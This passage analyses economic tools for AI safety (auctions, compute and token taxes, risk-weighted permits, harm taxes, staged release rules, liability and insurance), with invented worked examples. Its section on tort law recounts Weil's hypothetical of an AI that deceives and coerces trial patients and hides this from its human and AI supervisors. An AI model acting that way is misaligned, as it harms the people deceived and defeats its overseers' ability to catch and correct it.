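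The weight given to each risk can decide which model wins. Suppose one model scores 0.9 for protection against cyber misuse and 0.6 for protection against biological misuse, and another scores 0.7 and 0.75. If the two risks count equally, the first model wins by 0.75 to 0.725. If biological risk counts for 60% of the score, the second wins by 0.73 to 0.72. A developer that knows the weights will spend its money where each dollar raises its score the most.

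Random error in the score also weakens the incentive. Suppose two equally safe developers compete for a $20 million prize, and one can improve its true score by 2 points. If each measured score has a standard error of 1 point, the improvement raises that developer's chance of winning from 50% to 92%, which is worth $8.4 million. With a standard error of 5 points, the chance rises only to 61%, which is worth $2.2 million. At a plain pass mark, by contrast, a less precise test can lead developers to leave a bigger safety margin. As with a charge on a measured score, developers in an auction would have reason to game their scores even when they are well above the minimum.

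The other main assumption is that safer models always cost more, and that the extra cost is the same for every developer. Bornstein and colleagues tested the first part on a small scale. They trained image classifiers to tell men from women and varied the share of training pictures that showed people from a racial minority. As the share rose from 5% to 50%, the gap in error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4 on their measure. Each increase narrowed the gap, though the first, from 5% to 10%, narrowed it only slightly.

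That experiment uses more balanced data to stand in for spending and fairness to stand in for the safety score, which is very different from training a frontier model to resist attackers. Spending also isn't always a good guide to safety across companies, since a developer with a clever method might build a safer model for less money than a rival. The auction would still reward the safer model, but the formula would no longer predict the bids. Bornstein and colleagues also cite research in which larger models were harder to attack. But a larger model may be more dangerous once someone breaks its safeguards, so a score that measured only resistance to attack could reward a developer for taking on more risk.

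The auction still gives developers a reason to improve if someone discovers a new way to trick every model, because all the scores fall together and the ranking may hardly change. The minimum then stops the regulator from rewarding the best of a bad group. A tacit agreement to do no more than pass would also be fragile, because a developer that spent slightly more than the rest would win the prize.

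Luck in the pairing matters more when there are only a handful of frontier developers. If six entered, the two safest might be paired with each other, so the second safest would get nothing while the fourth safest could win. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the random pairings many times, or giving each developer a share of the prize based on its rank, so that one in the middle gets half.

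A contest gives developers a reason to keep safety methods to themselves, because a developer that publishes a better way to block attacks helps its rivals beat it. If six developers would each become safer by using the method, the harm from keeping it secret could easily outweigh the benefit of the extra safety work that the prize pays for. The regulator could make publication a condition of the prize, but a developer might then keep its best method out of the contest. Raising the minimum each year to match the previous winners would cause a similar problem, because it would bring back the ratchet effect.

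## What would a tax, permit or subsidy for AI safety attach to?

A sulphur tax is charged per tonne of sulphur, which a monitor in a chimney can measure. AI safety has no such unit, so a price on it has to be based on something else: the computation that goes into a model, how much people use it, an estimate of its risk, or the harm it has done. Developers will then try to reduce whatever they are charged for.

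| Charge on | Who could measure it | What the developer would do to pay less | What it would have no new reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer and its cloud provider | Train with less compute | Make a model of a given size safer |
| Use, in tokens or electricity | The seller, the cloud provider or the electricity company | Shorten answers, save energy, lose some customers | Refuse dangerous requests more reliably |
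| Estimated risk | A regulator or independent evaluators | Reduce the risks in the estimate, or influence the estimate | Reduce risks that the estimate leaves out |
| Realised harm | Investigators and courts, afterwards | Reduce the harm it expects to pay for | Guard against harm it thinks won't happen or couldn't pay for |

Governments have started to tax the physical resources AI uses. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. None of the enacted measures they describe puts a price on how dangerous a model is, though their examples are mostly American and such a price might exist elsewhere. For now, predictions about how developers would respond to one come from economic models, not observed behaviour.

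### Compute

Suppose a government charges $60 million for every 10^25 FLOP of training, and a developer plans a run of exactly that size. In the earlier model, which uses invented numbers, raising safety from 0 to 0.6 would cost the developer $18 million and spare outsiders $36 million of harm. The tax would be $60 million either way, and the developer could reduce it only by using less compute.

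The tax can discourage safety work. If the developer needs 20% more compute to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, the tax adds $12 million to the cost of that work. Exempting safety training would give developers a reason to label other training as safety training, as it would under a compute threshold.

A compute tax may still reduce risk if it slows the growth of training runs, because researchers would have more time to study each generation of models.

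Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, tries to bring safety into the bill. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue tradable permits for it. Independent evaluations would help set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that

permits needed = training compute × risk multiplier

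Suppose a permit for 10^25 FLOP costs $10 million. A developer with a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a multiplier of 1.5 needs 7.5 permits, at a cost of $75 million. If better safeguards bring the multiplier down to 1, the developer needs only five permits and saves $25 million. Unlike a plain compute tax, this scheme gives the developer a marginal incentive to make a model of a given size safer.

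That incentive comes entirely from the multiplier, which depends on the same kind of evaluation scores that developers can game. If the regulator set the multiplier in broad bands, it would also create notches. Another problem is that a developer needs permits before it trains a model, when evaluators can't yet test it. They would have to judge the developer's plans and previous model, or adjust the bill after training.

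The cap also lets developers turn safety improvements into more training. If the regulator issues 30 permits and every developer has a multiplier of 1.5, they can use 20 × 10^25 FLOP between them. If they all lower their multipliers to 1, the same permits cover 30 × 10^25. Each run is safer for its size, but with 50% more frontier training, total risk as the regulator weights it is unchanged. To reduce the total, the regulator would have to withdraw permits as developers improved.

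Christoph concedes that "Compute is not harm" and expects that it will be hard to define high-stakes runs and to stop developers from splitting them up. Still, the proposal comes closer to targeting catastrophic risk than the token tax and the energy scheme described below, because it covers the largest runs and rewards lower misuse risk. It also aims to spend the money from permit auctions on audits and evaluation in countries that lack them.

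### Use

AI companies usually bill by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on token sales. At a rate of 10%, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sells. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business supplies to another would be exempt.

Their purpose is to protect government revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers, whose taxes supply much of that revenue. They contrast these economic risks with the dangers of capable models, which most AI safety research addresses. Because the tax applies where people use a model, a country without its own data centres would also collect some of the money.

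The tax would do very little for safety. A developer would owe the same on a dollar of tokens whether they helped a student or an attacker. An attacker who bought $1,000 of tokens to break into a company's network would pay at most $100 in tax, which is negligible for a crime that might bring in millions. A tax on sales would also miss tokens that a developer uses for its own research and tokens that someone generates by running a downloaded model on their own computer. Irwin and colleagues list such self-hosted models as a problem for further research.

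Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that runs the model measure the tax base. The company would first try to verify the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and it would call for an audit with access to the system's internals only if that failed too. They rate a tax on FLOP as just as easy to audit as a tax on tokens, but more likely to hold back innovation.

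Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would charge for use through tradable energy allowances. Marco Bornstein also led the work on the safety auction, but this proposal is about energy use and about access for small companies and academics. It covers only inference, the computation a model does when it answers people, because they think a cap on training would be too harsh on research. Each company would get free allowances according to a formula:

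allowances = amount of computation × benchmark energy per computation × assistance factor

For example, a company that does 100 units of computation, with a benchmark of 1 and an assistance factor of 1, gets 100 allowances. If its computers need only 0.8 units of energy per unit of computation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell the other 20 to a less efficient rival.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies in their model compute less once allowances have a price. They assume that a model's errors fall as 1/x^k when a company uses x units of computation, where k describes how quickly more computation helps. If each unit costs a and an allowance for it costs b, the company's best choice is

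x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

With k = 1 and a = 0.01, a company uses 10 units of computation when allowances are free. If allowances add 0.01 to the cost of each unit, it uses about 7.1. The model has no term for safety, so the proof covers only the quantity of computation.

The proof also assumes that each company's allowances are fixed for the year, but the proposed formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. If a company exactly at the benchmark did one more unit of computation, it would use up an allowance now and might get it back in a later year. It would still have a reason to use less energy per computation, but much less reason to do fewer computations.

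An energy charge could also discourage some safeguards. If a developer has a second model check every answer for signs of misuse, and this adds 5% to its computation, it needs about 5% more allowances, so it would save money by switching the monitor off. The regulator could offset this by giving safer developers a higher assistance factor. Bornstein and Bedi already suggest lowering the factor for companies that break the scheme's rules. Adjusting it for safety would make it similar to Christoph's multiplier, and it would also require a reliable safety score.

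A tax that changes nobody's behaviour can still help by paying for oversight. Faivre and Cen note that the US budget for 2026 gave at least $55 million to the standards agency NIST for AI research, including up to $10 million for the government's centre for AI testing. They suggest taxing unusually high profits as one response to the risks of large models that can do both good and harm, though they acknowledge that such a tax doesn't price particular harms. A 25% tax on profits would cut the after-tax cost of a $2 million safeguard to $1.5 million, but it would also take 25% of any extra earnings the safeguard brought in, so a safeguard that wasn't worth buying before the tax still wouldn't be. The revenue could, however, pay for better evaluations, which any charge on risk depends on.

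### Harm that has already happened

A government could avoid proxies by waiting to see what harm a model does and then taxing the developer for it. This works much like strict liability, except that the government collects the money. The tax fails if the developer doesn't expect the harm, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows in the most detailed economic model of the problem.

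Their model has one developer, a population of possible users and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its product to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also exposes more people. In the second period, the developer releases the product to everyone or withdraws it. Total harm rises with the number of users, and most of it falls on other people. The developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the regulator is.

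A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the disagreement matters. A full release earns the developer $40 million per period, which is also what the product is worth to its users. If the product is dangerous, a full release does $400 million of harm to outsiders per period. The regulator thinks there is a 25% chance it is dangerous, while the developer honestly puts the chance at 5%.

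| Amounts in millions of dollars, per period | Regulator's view | Developer's view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the product is dangerous | 25% | 5% |
| Expected harm from full release | 100 | 20 |
| Value of full release after that harm | −60 | +20 |

Under a tax equal to the actual harm, the developer expects to pay $20 million and earn $40 million, so it releases the product to everyone at once. If it shared the regulator's view, it would expect to pay $100 million and would hold back. The tax matches the harm in every case, but the developer decides before the tax is charged, so it acts on its own estimate.

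A tax may not deter a developer that can't pay it in full, even when the two sides agree. Guerreiro and colleagues examine a tax capped at the developer's revenue. With a 25% chance of danger and a maximum payment of $40 million, the developer expects to pay only $10 million, so it releases the model.

Bornstein and Bedi briefly mention a way to secure some of the money beforehand. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if its model had caused no safety problems. With a deposit of $100 million, a safeguard that cut the chance of an incident from 3% to 2% would be worth $1 million to the developer. But if the developer lost the whole deposit for any incident, it would have no extra reason to prevent the worst ones and a strong reason to hide small ones.

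### Risk as the regulator estimates it

The alternative is to tax expected harm, using the regulator's estimate. In the example, a full release would cost the developer $100 million in tax, so it wouldn't release an untested product. If a test showed the product was harmless, the tax would be zero and the developer would go ahead. If the test showed it was dangerous, the tax would rise to $400 million and the developer would withdraw it.

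So the tax gets the release decision right, at least by the regulator's estimate. It goes wrong over the size of the test. Suppose the chance that a test reveals the truth is the square root of the share of the public that takes part, so a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance. If m is that share, testing has an immediate expected cost of 60m million dollars, since the product is worth $40 million and the regulator expects $100 million of harm. A clear result then allows a $40 million release if the product turns out to be harmless. The regulator thinks the chance of that is 75%, so testing is worth

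30√m − 60m

which is highest when m is 6.25%. The developer pays the same 60m, through the tax, but it is 95% sure that a clear result would be good news. It therefore values testing at

38√m − 60m

and would test on about 10% of the public. If the product is dangerous, that exposes 60% more people than the regulator wants.

The regulator could correct this with a surcharge of 8√m million dollars, the difference between the two expressions. At the regulator's preferred size the surcharge would be $2 million, and the developer would choose that size. But to calculate the surcharge, the regulator has to know that the developer puts the danger at 5%. If the regulator asks, the developer can claim to believe 25%, pay no surcharge and still test on 10% of the public.

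Developers' beliefs are much harder to audit than compute or sales. Guerreiro and colleagues show that if the regulator can't observe those beliefs, the best constant tax per user is one that is right on average. Very optimistic developers then test too widely and more cautious ones too narrowly.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend a rule with two stages:

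1. The regulator allows immediate release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm. Otherwise it limits the developer to a test of a certain size.
2. After the test, everyone updates their estimates, and the regulator either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

In the example, the regulator would cap the test at 6.25% of the public. Every developer more optimistic than the regulator would like a larger test, so each tests at the cap. The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each developer is, and the cap still works when developers can't pay for the harm they cause.

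In their first working paper, from 2023, the economists favoured mandatory testing combined with liability for harm. By March 2025 they had moved to the two-stage rule (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), which they kept in the May 2026 version. That version also cites a real example of limited release, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which restricted access to Claude Mythos in April 2026. Anthropic restricted access voluntarily, so the example shows that a developer may test before a wide release, but not how a developer would respond to a cap.

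The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the rule is optimal by those beliefs. If the developer in the example were right about the 5%, an immediate full release would be worth $20 million a period net of harm, and the cap would lose most of that in the first period. The case for the rule depends on regulators' estimates being better than developers', or at least less biased. That is plausible, since developers have a product to sell, but the model only assumes it.

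It also matters whether the developer can take the product back. In the economic model, testing on the public has no value if an early release is irreversible, so the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A developer that lets people download its AI model is close to this case because it can't recall the copies. A developer that keeps the AI model on its own servers can switch it off, although that wouldn't undo an attack someone had already carried out with its help.

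The model's biggest gap for AI safety is that the developer can't make its product safer. It has already designed the product and chooses only how many people get it. The result therefore shows that a limit can control release better than a tax when beliefs differ, but it doesn't show which one better encourages safeguards. A developer that expects the regulator to judge its test results has a reason to prepare, but once it is confident of approval, the rule gives it no reason to do more.

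A sufficiently steep tax can copy the two-stage rule exactly. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one that takes all of a developer's revenue, and sometimes more, unless the developer chooses the right number of users and so pays nothing. Although this is called a tax, it has a notch (a sudden jump in the amount owed) instead of a steady price. A tax at a constant rate per user fails in their model.

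### Does paying become permission?

Faivre and Cen warn that a company may treat a tax as a cost of doing business and even as a moral licence to carry on. They cite *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks and counted parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents more than ten minutes late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks and stayed at the higher level when the centres dropped the fine after week 16. It hardly changed at the four centres that never had a fine.

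One explanation is that parents had felt obliged not to keep the teachers waiting, and the fine let them buy the extra time cheaply instead. The study doesn't show that fines generally backfire. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have brought most parents in on time, and the bag fees described earlier reduced bag use.

The size of the charge matters just as much in the safety model, where a small tax on risk could be worse than none. Suppose a developer keeps safety at 0.3 because its staff and the public expect it to, and any tax on risk would make it drop that commitment and respond only to the price. With the old methods, a tax of $10 million per unit of risk would lead it to lower safety to 0.1. A tax of $30 million would leave safety at 0.3, and one of $60 million would raise it to 0.6. Nobody has tested whether AI companies would behave like the parents in Haifa, and a company that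 already looks mainly at profit has no such commitment to lose.

A tax equal to the full harm is meant to allow activities that are worth more than the damage they do, so a developer that pays it and carries on isn't cheating. This reasoning fails when money can't repair the damage. If a model helped to start a pandemic, collecting $1 billion from its developer would punish the developer but wouldn't reverse the deaths. Faivre and Cen single out irreversible harms, including those from unsafe AI development, and argue that it may be wrong to price some violations of rights at all, such as loss of privacy and discrimination.

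Companies can also avoid a tax by moving or reorganizing their work. A developer that owes $60 million on a training run at home would save $50 million by spending $10 million to move the run to a country without the tax. The finished model could still serve customers everywhere, so the risk to the home country would be the same. Faivre and Cen also expect companies to relabel AI work as something else or split into separate firms. A tax at the point of sale, such as the token tax, is harder to escape by moving computers, but this kind of tax has the weakest connection to danger.

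The case for taxation is partly practical. Governments already know how to audit companies' accounts, and the US Congress can pass many tax measures with a simple majority when other laws would need more votes. These are good reasons to expect that an AI tax could pass and raise money, but they don't make risk any easier to measure.

### Paying developers for safety work

A government can also reward safety through tax credits, or by preferring safer suppliers when it buys AI. The effect depends on whether it rewards spending or results.

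A tax credit for safety research normally reimburses part of what a developer spends. In the safety model, a 20% credit cuts the developer's cost of reaching safety level s from 50s² to 40s² million dollars. If nothing else rewards safety, the developer still chooses zero, because safety costs money and earns it nothing. If customers would pay $35 million per unit of safety, the credit raises its choice from 0.35 to about 0.44. Under a pass mark of 0.6, the developer would do no more than pass in either case, and the government would pay it $3.6 million for work the law already required.

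Tax credits for safety research are relatively easy to administer because accountants can check invoices, but someone still has to decide what counts as safety research. A developer would claim the credit for as much work as it could, including training it would have done anyway to improve the product.

Paying for results gives a different incentive. Suppose a developer has the better methods from the earlier example, which really do cost only 40s², and the government pays $60 million per unit of safety above the pass mark of 0.6. The developer raises its safety to 0.75, as it did under the charge on risk, and a payment can't stop it from launching, as a charge might. But taxpayers bear the cost, and the government needs a score that it can trust both at and above the pass mark.

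Faivre and Cen discuss a cheaper version, in which companies whose models do well on public benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy pay less tax. If the government waives a $20 million tax for every model that refuses at least 95% of dangerous test requests, it has set a pass mark. The waiver gives a developer at 94% a strong reason to improve, but gives one at 96% no reason to go further. A discount that grew with the score would keep rewarding improvement, but it would also keep rewarding developers for gaming the benchmark, which Faivre and Cen also expect.

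Government agencies face the same choice when purchasing. An agency could accept bids only from certified developers, which rewards them for reaching the certified level but not for exceeding it. Or it could score the bids and treat each extra 0.01 of safety as $500,000 off the price, or $50 million per unit of safety. This has the same effect as customers paying that amount in the earlier example. A developer with the better methods goes slightly past a pass mark of 0.6, and one with the old methods stays at the mark.

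Purchasing has a limit that tax credits don't, because an agency tends to ask for what protects the agency, such as secure data and accurate answers. People who might be harmed when someone else misuses the same model aren't party to the contract. A developer could also sell the agency a separate, safer version while selling the ordinary one to everyone else. A purchasing preference would protect outsiders better if it scored every model the developer sells.

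## Do liability and insurance put a price on AI risk?

Liability, like a tax on harm that has already happened, needs no proxy for risk. How much the prospect of paying encourages a developer to be careful depends on whether the court applies strict liability or negligence and, for a catastrophe, on how much the developer owns. Most of what we know about this comes from economic theory and other industries.

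### A pass mark and a price in the same body of law

In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School compares negligence and strict liability by adding the cost of care to the expected harm:

total cost = x + p(x) × h

Here x is what the developer spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. The example below uses an AI agent that could do $100 million of damage to strangers, and all the other figures are invented.

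| Amounts in millions of dollars | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Developer's bill, strict liability | Developer's bill, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Testing | 2 | 5% | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Testing and monitoring | 4 | 2% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Testing, monitoring and an outside audit | 7 | 1% | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Testing and monitoring together cost society the least, $6 million, and the developer chooses them under either rule. Under strict liability, it does so because it pays the total cost itself. Under negligence, a developer that has done both owes no damages if the court regards them as reasonable care. Its bill then drops from $7 million to $4 million, the same kind of notch that a pass mark creates.

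Negligence and strict liability give the developer different incentives once it is careful enough to avoid liability for negligence. Suppose a new market for the agent would earn $5 million and needs the same precautions. The developer enters under negligence, because it pays only $4 million, but stays out under strict liability, because it expects to pay $6 million. Shavell calls this choice the activity level and shows that firms do too much of a risky activity under negligence, however carefully they do it.

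Negligence also gives developers no reason to take precautions that a court can't observe. Having staff read a sample of the agent's transcripts might cost $500,000 and cut the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. This would lower the developer's expected payments by $1 million under strict liability but not at all under negligence, because a court could hardly tell how carefully the staff had read them.

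Judges also need less information under strict liability. They need to know the harm and who caused it, whereas under negligence they must also work out how much care the developer should have taken and how much it took. Because AI changes so fast, they would probably fall back on other developers' practices as the standard, which gives no developer a reason to invent better ones.

Negligence is nevertheless the usual rule. American courts generally keep strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, though Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, both of which attract strict liability. Because the activity must be uncommon, a court might accept the comparison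 for training a frontier model, which few companies do, but reject it for using a chatbot, which is now common.

### Harms that nobody can collect on

A victim sues only if the case is worth bringing. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident does $100 of harm and a lawsuit costs the victim $200. The injurer could cut the chance of the accident from 100% to 1% by spending $1, but has no reason to because it knows that nobody will sue. A chatbot error that costs each of a million users $100 fits this pattern, unless the users can combine their claims. Courts are also an expensive way to make injurers pay for harm. Shavell cites estimates that legal and administrative costs are a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

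The need to prove causation lowers the price further. In the earlier safety model, if courts could trace only one harm in four back to the developer, it would choose a safety level of 0.15 instead of 0.6. Quadrupling the damages would restore the incentive, but only if the court knew the fraction was a quarter.

The limit on what a company can pay is harder to overcome. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident costing $100,000 like one costing $30,000. The same holds for a large AI developer. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer with $500 billion in assets can't lose more than those assets, so its expected loss is at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm.

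Now suppose a $400 million safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would spare society $5 billion of expected harm, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $250 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. A safeguard that shrank the catastrophe from $10 trillion to $1 trillion without making it less likely would save the developer nothing, because either catastrophe would bankrupt it.

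Negligence does better here. If a court would count the $400 million safeguard as reasonable care, a developer that buys it escapes liability and saves the whole $500 million. Shavell proves more generally that negligence leads some injurers with limited assets to take proper care when strict liability wouldn't. So for the largest harms, the pass-mark design can give the stronger incentive if courts know which safeguards to require and could still enforce a judgment.

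The $500 billion in the example is generous. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026, in what *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest initial public offering on record. That money would cover less than 1% of a $10 trillion loss. An AI company's market value depends mostly on what investors expect it to earn, so it would presumably collapse after a disaster, when victims needed to collect. If the disaster were bad enough, there might be no working courts to hear their claims.

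### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if a developer can't pay for a catastrophe after it happens, courts should charge it for the risk of one when a smaller accident occurs. He proposes strict liability for ordinary harm, plus punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own loss) for accidents that could easily have been far worse.

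His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a risky drug trial. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system supervising it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The calculation is then:

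- Compensation: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million.
- Expected catastrophic harm: 0.2% × $1 trillion = $2 billion.
- Punitive damages for each patient: $2 billion ÷ 100 = $20 million.

The developer owes $2.01 billion for $10 million of injuries. A large company can pay that sum, unlike compensation for a catastrophe.

The award puts the full price on the risk only if the small failure is certain to happen and reach court. A developer that thought the chance of this was 10% would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by multiplying the award by ten, but a $20 billion judgment might bankrupt a smaller developer, which would bring back the problem of limited assets.

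American law would have to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and dislike awards many times the victim's loss, such as the 200 to 1 ratio in Weil's example. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but would prefer legislatures to do it, because developers need to know what they might owe before they make decisions.

The jury has to estimate the 0.2% risk. An estimate of 0.1% would make the punitive award $1 billion, and 0.5% would make it $5 billion. Weil replies that regulators also need an estimate of the risk, and must make theirs earlier, whereas a jury knows how the system failed. Juries do have that advantage, but a failure in one drug trial may still be weak evidence of the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Random differences between juries needn't distort a large developer's choices much, since it responds to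 the average award it expects, but a bias shared by juries would. For example, if jurors who had just heard from injured patients tended to double the estimate, the price on the risk would also double.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives, and worry that strict liability could hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. As with the charge on risk in the earlier model, that holds only if the developer receives all the benefits. Otherwise, the developer may drop a project whose benefits to users would have outweighed the risk. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits directly instead of letting developers pass their risks on to others. This works in theory, but the government must be able to identify the benefits.

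Weil also says his scheme would fail if catastrophes came without any smaller warning, because there would be no near miss to charge for. It would also fail if developers learned to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he concedes that liability could give companies strong reasons to do that. He proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that a developer would pay most for accidents whose prevention also makes a catastrophe less likely. A jury would then have to estimate that correlation too, which would also be difficult.

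Liability doesn't cover some harm at all. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI speeds up in response, and a model OpenAI rushed injures someone. No court would hold Meta responsible for that injury. As with the taxes discussed earlier, a developer may also be able to avoid liability by operating from a country whose courts don't enforce the judgment.

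### When an insurer passes the price on

Insurance could cover damages that exceed a developer's assets, but a developer has little reason to buy it voluntarily. In Shavell's 1986 example, the person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. The developer with $500 billion has even less reason to insure, because full cover for the $10 trillion catastrophe would cost at least $10 billion, the expected harm, and protect it from an expected loss of $500 million. Weil therefore wants the law to require insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. According to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026), this remains one of the three parts of his framework.

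*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken precautions when they can't. Suppose the developer of the agent must insure the full $100 million. An insurer that can observe the developer's precautions will charge $10 million for no care, $5 million with testing, and $2 million with testing and monitoring. After adding the cost of care, the developer's total costs are the same as under strict liability, so it tests and monitors.

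An insurer that can't observe a developer's precautions has to charge the same premium whether or not the developer takes them. The developer saves money by taking none, and the insurer, expecting this, charges $10 million. The insurer can restore part of the incentive by making the developer bear the first $50 million of any loss. Testing then reduces the developer's expected losses by $2.5 million and costs $2 million, so the developer tests. Monitoring would also cost $2 million but reduce them by only another $1.5 million, so the developer doesn't monitor.

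Shavell expects insurers to be better at checking equipment than behaviour. They can check cheaply whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but not how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could more easily confirm that a developer has a monitoring system than find out whether anyone acts on the alerts.

### What insurers did in nuclear power and elsewhere

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a catastrophe. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for a radiological accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an international version, the Paris Convention, which combines at least €700 million of private insurance with €500 million from national governments and €300 million from governments jointly. The total, at least €1.5 billion,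 would cover about 0.02% of a $10 trillion loss.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes applying the same model to AI. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, however careful it had been, and would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that bankruptcy already caps what developers pay, so a liability cap does not necessarily favor them. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, a developer with $50 billion in assets expects to lose at most $50 million. If it had to insure up to a cap of $200 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million, four times the incentive. For a developer with $500 billion, the same cap would cut the expected loss from $500 million to $200 million. Trout recommends a cap well above what developers could pay themselves, so $200 billion would be too low for the larger company, but he also doubts that a much higher cap would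 make anyone more careful.

Weil wants developers or their insurers to carry the extreme risk from AI. He rejects the nuclear model, in which the state caps liability and relies on regulation. The state can do that for reactors, he argues, because engineers know how to make them safe enough, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe enough.

The nuclear power industry offers more evidence about inspection than about prices. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that covers plants' liability to outsiders, sends specialised engineers to inspect the plants and shares its recommendations. A second insurer, owned by the utilities, requires its members to join an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. That body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by taking warnings he had ignored to the board and the federal regulator. This resembles management-based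 regulation, backed by pressure from other companies because one bad accident would damage them all. Trout argues from how the system works and doesn't compare accident rates with and without insurance. Strict federal regulation also applied to these plants, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of insurance.

Insurers have improved safety in other ways too. For example, car insurers fund the body that produced the crash tests described earlier. Cyber insurance has been less encouraging. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS argues that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers priced the risk without checking on their customers closely enough to discipline them.

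### What insurers have done about AI

By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would have excluded any claim arising from any use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

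Insurers have retreated less than those filings suggest. AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap*, a newsletter article. The law firm Jones Day's *A-Eye On Coverage* (2026) said in April that many traditional policies still covered AI losses. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026 in Hindustan Times. But this kind of cover does little for safety, because an insurer that hasn't asked about a customer's AI can't charge less for safer AI.

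Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and almost never pays much more than double that. If all 1,000 customers rely on the same model and fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

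The insurance that developers themselves can buy is tiny compared with the risk. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy for AI errors with a limit of $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it doesn't exist. He sells AI insurance, so he gains if people see a shortage. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic has less reason than Lewin-Smith to exaggerate, although companies going public tend to list every risk they can think of.

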